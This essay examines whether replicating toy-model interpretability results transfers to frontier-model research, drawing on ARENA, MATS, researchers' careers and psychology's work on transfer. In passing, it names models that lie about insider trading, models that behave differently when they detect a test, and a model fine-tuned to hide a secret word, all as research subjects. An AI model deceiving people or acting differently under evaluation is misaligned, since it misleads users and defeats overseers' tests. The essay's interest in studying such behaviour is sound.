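| Rebuild probes that separate true statements from false ones, then try to break them | A newer model than the original study used | Probing, building datasets |
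| Form a hypothesis from an attribution graph and test it another way | Gemma 2B | Reading graphs, designing prompts |
| Discover a secret word that a model has learned to hide | A model fine-tuned for the purpose | Sparse autoencoders, questioning the model |

The first three replicate or extend published work, and none of the five uses a network trained on an artificial task. So Nanda still values replication, but he has changed his mind about which models to practise on.

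In the first month, he still wants learners to be able to code the main techniques on a small model such as GPT-2 Small. One exercise is to make a steering vector from 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then have another language model rate how happy the steered model's output sounds. For later work, his default model in 2025 was Qwen3.

Better alternatives are part of the reason for the change. Nanda points out that interpretability researchers once had to practise on dull problems such as modular addition, but can now study models that lie about insider trading or behave differently when they detect a test. An hour spent on a toy model therefore takes the place of more valuable work than it did in 2022, even if it teaches as much. His advice draws on years of supervising newcomers, though he presents it as opinion and doesn't compare learners who followed different routes.

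### Other people who started with toy models

Several other researchers have moved from toy models to very large ones. Tom Lieberum, who noticed the periodicity in an early version of the modular-addition network, was later first author of the Chinchilla study. His case shows that both kinds of work can suit the same person, though not that the first prepared him for the second.

Callum McDougall, who wrote many of ARENA's exercises, has probably replicated more interpretability papers than most people. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes his process, which begins with replicating the source material and making sure he understands it. For superposition, he started from Anthropic's notebook and went well beyond it. For a paper on function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a particular task, he worked mostly from the paper itself and could ask some of its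 authors questions.

McDougall later co-wrote Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku and was first author of the technical paper on *Gemma Scope 2*. His record is encouraging for people who like replication, but he had to understand each paper well enough to turn it into exercises for other people, which is much harder than completing them. He also replicated work on larger models, not just toy ones.

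Tom Henighan worked on both the superposition paper and the Claude 3.5 Haiku study. In Anthropic's research updates for April 2024, he compares the superposition hypothesis to the theory of caloric, an invisible fluid that scientists once believed carried heat. Caloric doesn't exist, but Sadi Carnot used the theory to work out principles of heat engines that engineers still rely on. Henighan thinks experiments may well disprove the superposition hypothesis too, but that it could still be useful in the meantime. A learner who has just watched five features form a pentagon in a toy model may find it hard to treat the hypothesis as provisional.

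Olah has also kept returning to the early work. In July 2025 Anthropic published his feature-based re-examination of the 2021 framework paper. The team could not extract features when it wrote the original.

All four of these researchers helped to produce toy results or teaching material, so their careers are weak evidence about people who only reproduce them. The field they entered was also very small. Anthropic estimated in April 2024 that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time posts worldwide, 17 of them on its own team. Many people who replicated the same papers must have gone into other work, and hardly anyone interviews them.

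### Arriving from other fields

Emmanuel Ameisen, by contrast, came to interpretability from applied machine learning. He had written a book about building products with machine learning, using methods much simpler than language models. At Anthropic he fine-tuned production models, read interpretability papers out of interest, and eventually changed teams. He became the lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs. His description of this route in Latent Space's 2025 podcast interview, *The Utility of Interpretability*, does not include toy models.

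Ameisen says the most productive people he knows find the quickest way to test an idea, get the experiment to run, and interpret it correctly. He doesn't think having ideas is usually the hard part of research. He says he has seen colleagues at Anthropic take these skills to a completely different team and do just as well. If he is right, toy replication is useful mainly because it involves running many experiments, and other kinds of machine-learning work would train the same skills. However, these colleagues may simply have been very capable people who would have done well anywhere.

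Ameisen also considers interpretability easier to enter than most sciences, because it is young and has few concepts to learn. He thinks someone who understands features and dictionary learning, the method behind sparse autoencoders, already knows much of what they need. When the hosts asked him what newcomers need to know, he began with superposition and described the five-feature toy model. His answer suggests that superposition is essential, but that people may be able to learn it from a good explanation and a diagram.

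His route isn't open to most beginners, since he already had years of experience and a job at a company with frontier-scale models. But he wasn't unusual on his team. In June 2024 Anthropic had 18 people working on interpretability, with backgrounds in neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics, data visualisation and software engineering. The team had hired ten people during 2023, after publishing its best-known toy papers. If all ten stayed, at most seven of the 17 team members in April 2024 were there when those papers came out, and most of the team that extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet arrived later. Some of them may have practised on toy models by themselves.

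In April 2025 Anthropic published "So You Want to Work in Mechanistic Interpretability?", an advice piece by Sam Zimmerman that divides applicants by what they are likely to lack. Experienced engineers often need to learn the basics of machine learning and get used to the uncertainty of basic science. Academics often have little experience with large, complicated codebases or with fast research in teams. Zimmerman advises them to fix bugs or add tests in established open-source projects, where more experienced programmers will review their code.

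Toy replication helps engineers more than physicists. An engineer who rebuilds the modular-addition study learns how training works and how to test a hypothesis, although the answer is already known. A physicist who does the same produces another small notebook and gets no practice with shared code, which is what makes engineering such a barrier in hiring. According to its advert for research scientists, Anthropic also accepts a strong research record in any field, together with some work on interpretability. One or two replications might help someone with such a record meet the interpretability requirement.

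### ARENA

Many newcomers study toy models through ARENA, a structured course. Its second run, in 2023, lasted six weeks. According to ARENA's report, that run covered neural networks, transformers, interpretability, reinforcement learning and large-scale training, and ended with an individual project. The course now lasts five weeks, with an optional first week on the basics. It takes place in person in London and also covers evaluating AI models.

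| Run | Dates | Participants | Average enjoyment, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | 2025 | 28 | 9.3 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 1 September to 3 October 2025 | 27 | 8.9 |
| ARENA 7.0 | 5 January to 6 February 2026 | 29 | 9.7 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 25 May to 26 June 2026 | 26 | 8.8 |

Participants like ARENA, and ten of the 26 in the most recent run gave it full marks. But enjoyment is a poor measure of skill, and people may be generous after five weeks of working hard with new friends. Participants' ratings of their own abilities at the start and end of the course are more relevant, but people who have finished exercises on sparse autoencoders will naturally feel better at using them.

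When it advertised its seventh run, ARENA (2025) reported that alumni had gone on to research fellowships such as MATS and LASR, and to engineering jobs at Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of these positions involve AI safety in general, so they aren't evidence about interpretability.

They are even weaker evidence about toy replication, which is a small part of the course. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a former participant and teaching assistant, reports that the last three days of the interpretability week offered five or six large notebooks. Each was often more than a day's work, and a day had about six working hours. Participants could sample two and then continue with the one they preferred, so someone could evidently complete ARENA without replicating either the superposition paper or the modular-addition paper. The writer had seen only two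 of the notebooks as a participant but was able to teach the others by skimming the start of each and helping people when they got stuck.

The writer's main complaint is that the exercises don't resemble research. They are small and self-contained, with one right answer and ready-made tests. Participants usually receive the training settings and have no time to tune them. The writer, who now manages researchers at MATS, thinks new researchers more often lack the ability to design an experiment, set up the computing and decide what to do next. The writer proposes replacing the notebooks with four one-week research projects, after an optional week on research engineering.

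It also argues that ARENA works largely as a signal, because the course selects people who would have done well anyway. Many participants have done safety research before they arrive. At least four people who took ARBOx, a two-week version of the course, went on to competitive fellowships. A member of ARENA's staff replied that their success could equally show that a structured course makes people better applicants. Four cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

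The same staff member described the closest thing to a comparison group, an unpublished ARENA analysis of applicants near the borderline for admission. Those who just get in should be similar to those who just miss out. In the analysis, attending made a difference, but the staff member acknowledged that having ARENA on an application could explain this even if the course taught people nothing.

According to someone who worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx, participants also said they gained confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which are hard to get from the same notebooks at home. They agreed strongly, at 9.15 out of 10, that the course had developed their technical skills. Nanda similarly emphasises confidence in his account of his own toy work. If confidence is a large part of what people gain, a toy project may help a career considerably without teaching much that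 applies directly to a large model.

### MATS

MATS takes people a stage further, into several months of full-time research with an experienced mentor. Each cohort now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. An analysis of a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 covers 123 people from the first eight cohorts. Most came from the sixth, seventh and eighth, so many had had little time to build a career.

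In the survey, alumni reported where they worked, what they had published, whether they had received funding, and how they thought MATS had helped. According to the analysis, the results are limited because alumni chose whether to answer, successful alumni were more likely to do so, and their views on what MATS did for them are subjective.

Suppose a programme has 300 alumni and 120 reply to a survey, of whom 80% work in the field. If only 40% of the other 180 do, the true figure is (96 + 72)/300 = 56%, which is 24 percentage points lower than the figure among those who replied.

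Nanda, who mentors at MATS, says that people new to interpretability often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months of starting with him. One of his former fellows, Paul Bogdan, was first author of *Thought Anchors*, a study of reasoning models. These results suggest that long training on toy models isn't necessary. But Nanda chooses his fellows from many applicants, suggests research questions to them and meets them every week, and he was surprised by how much difference the meetings made. Someone working through the same replications alone probably won't make the same progress.

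Comparing successive cohorts doesn't solve the problem either. Nanda noticed that his fellows became strikingly better within six months, and attributes a good part of this to better language models for coding. A programme that dropped its toy exercises during those six months would have seen its results improve, and might have wrongly credited the improvement to that change.

The number of jobs also affects these records. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* estimates that ARENA trains about 75 people a year, and MATS more than 200. The field has grown a lot since Anthropic counted 50 jobs, and many alumni want other kinds of safety work. Even so, some well-trained people will not find a job in interpretability because there are too few, and this is not evidence about whether their skills transferred.

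### What psychology would predict

Psychologists have studied transfer for over a century, and they have long disagreed about how common it is. In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued that much of the disagreement arose because researchers meant different things by "far". They proposed a taxonomy with six dimensions of context, so that a task can be near on one and far on another. Applied to toy replication, it looks roughly like this:

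| Dimension | Toy replication | Work on a frontier-scale model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Transformers and linear algebra | The same, with additions | Near |
| Place | A laptop or online notebook | Often a company's own systems | Fairly far |
| Time | During training | Months or years later | Far |
| Purpose | Learning | Results that other people will act on | Far |
| Company | Alone or in a pair | A team | Far |
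| Form | Writing code and reading plots | Much the same | Near |

This makes the question harder to answer with a single base rate. The studies of chess and memory training that Gobet and Sala reviewed mainly test transfer to a distant subject, but replicating toy-model results is close to interpreting frontier models in subject, among other dimensions.

Barnett and Ceci also distinguish between transferring a specific procedure, such as computing a recovery score, and transferring a general principle, such as looking for other explanations of a result. They also separate tasks by what a person has to remember. Some tasks only require people to carry out a method they have been told to use. Others require them to choose the right method from several, or to realise without prompting that something they once learned applies.

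Replication mostly involves the easiest of these, because the paper names the method. A researcher trying to understand a puzzling model has to think of using a Fourier transform without being told to, perhaps two years after last using one. This may be why people can complete a course and still feel lost in their first open-ended project.

Learners can make replication a harder and more useful exercise by trying to work out the results before reading them. Nanda suggests reading a paper's introduction, then predicting its methods and main results before continuing. Someone about to replicate the modular-addition study could load the trained network first and spend a day trying to explain it. This won't work for anyone who already knows that the network uses sine and cosine waves, so a less famous toy model would be a better choice.
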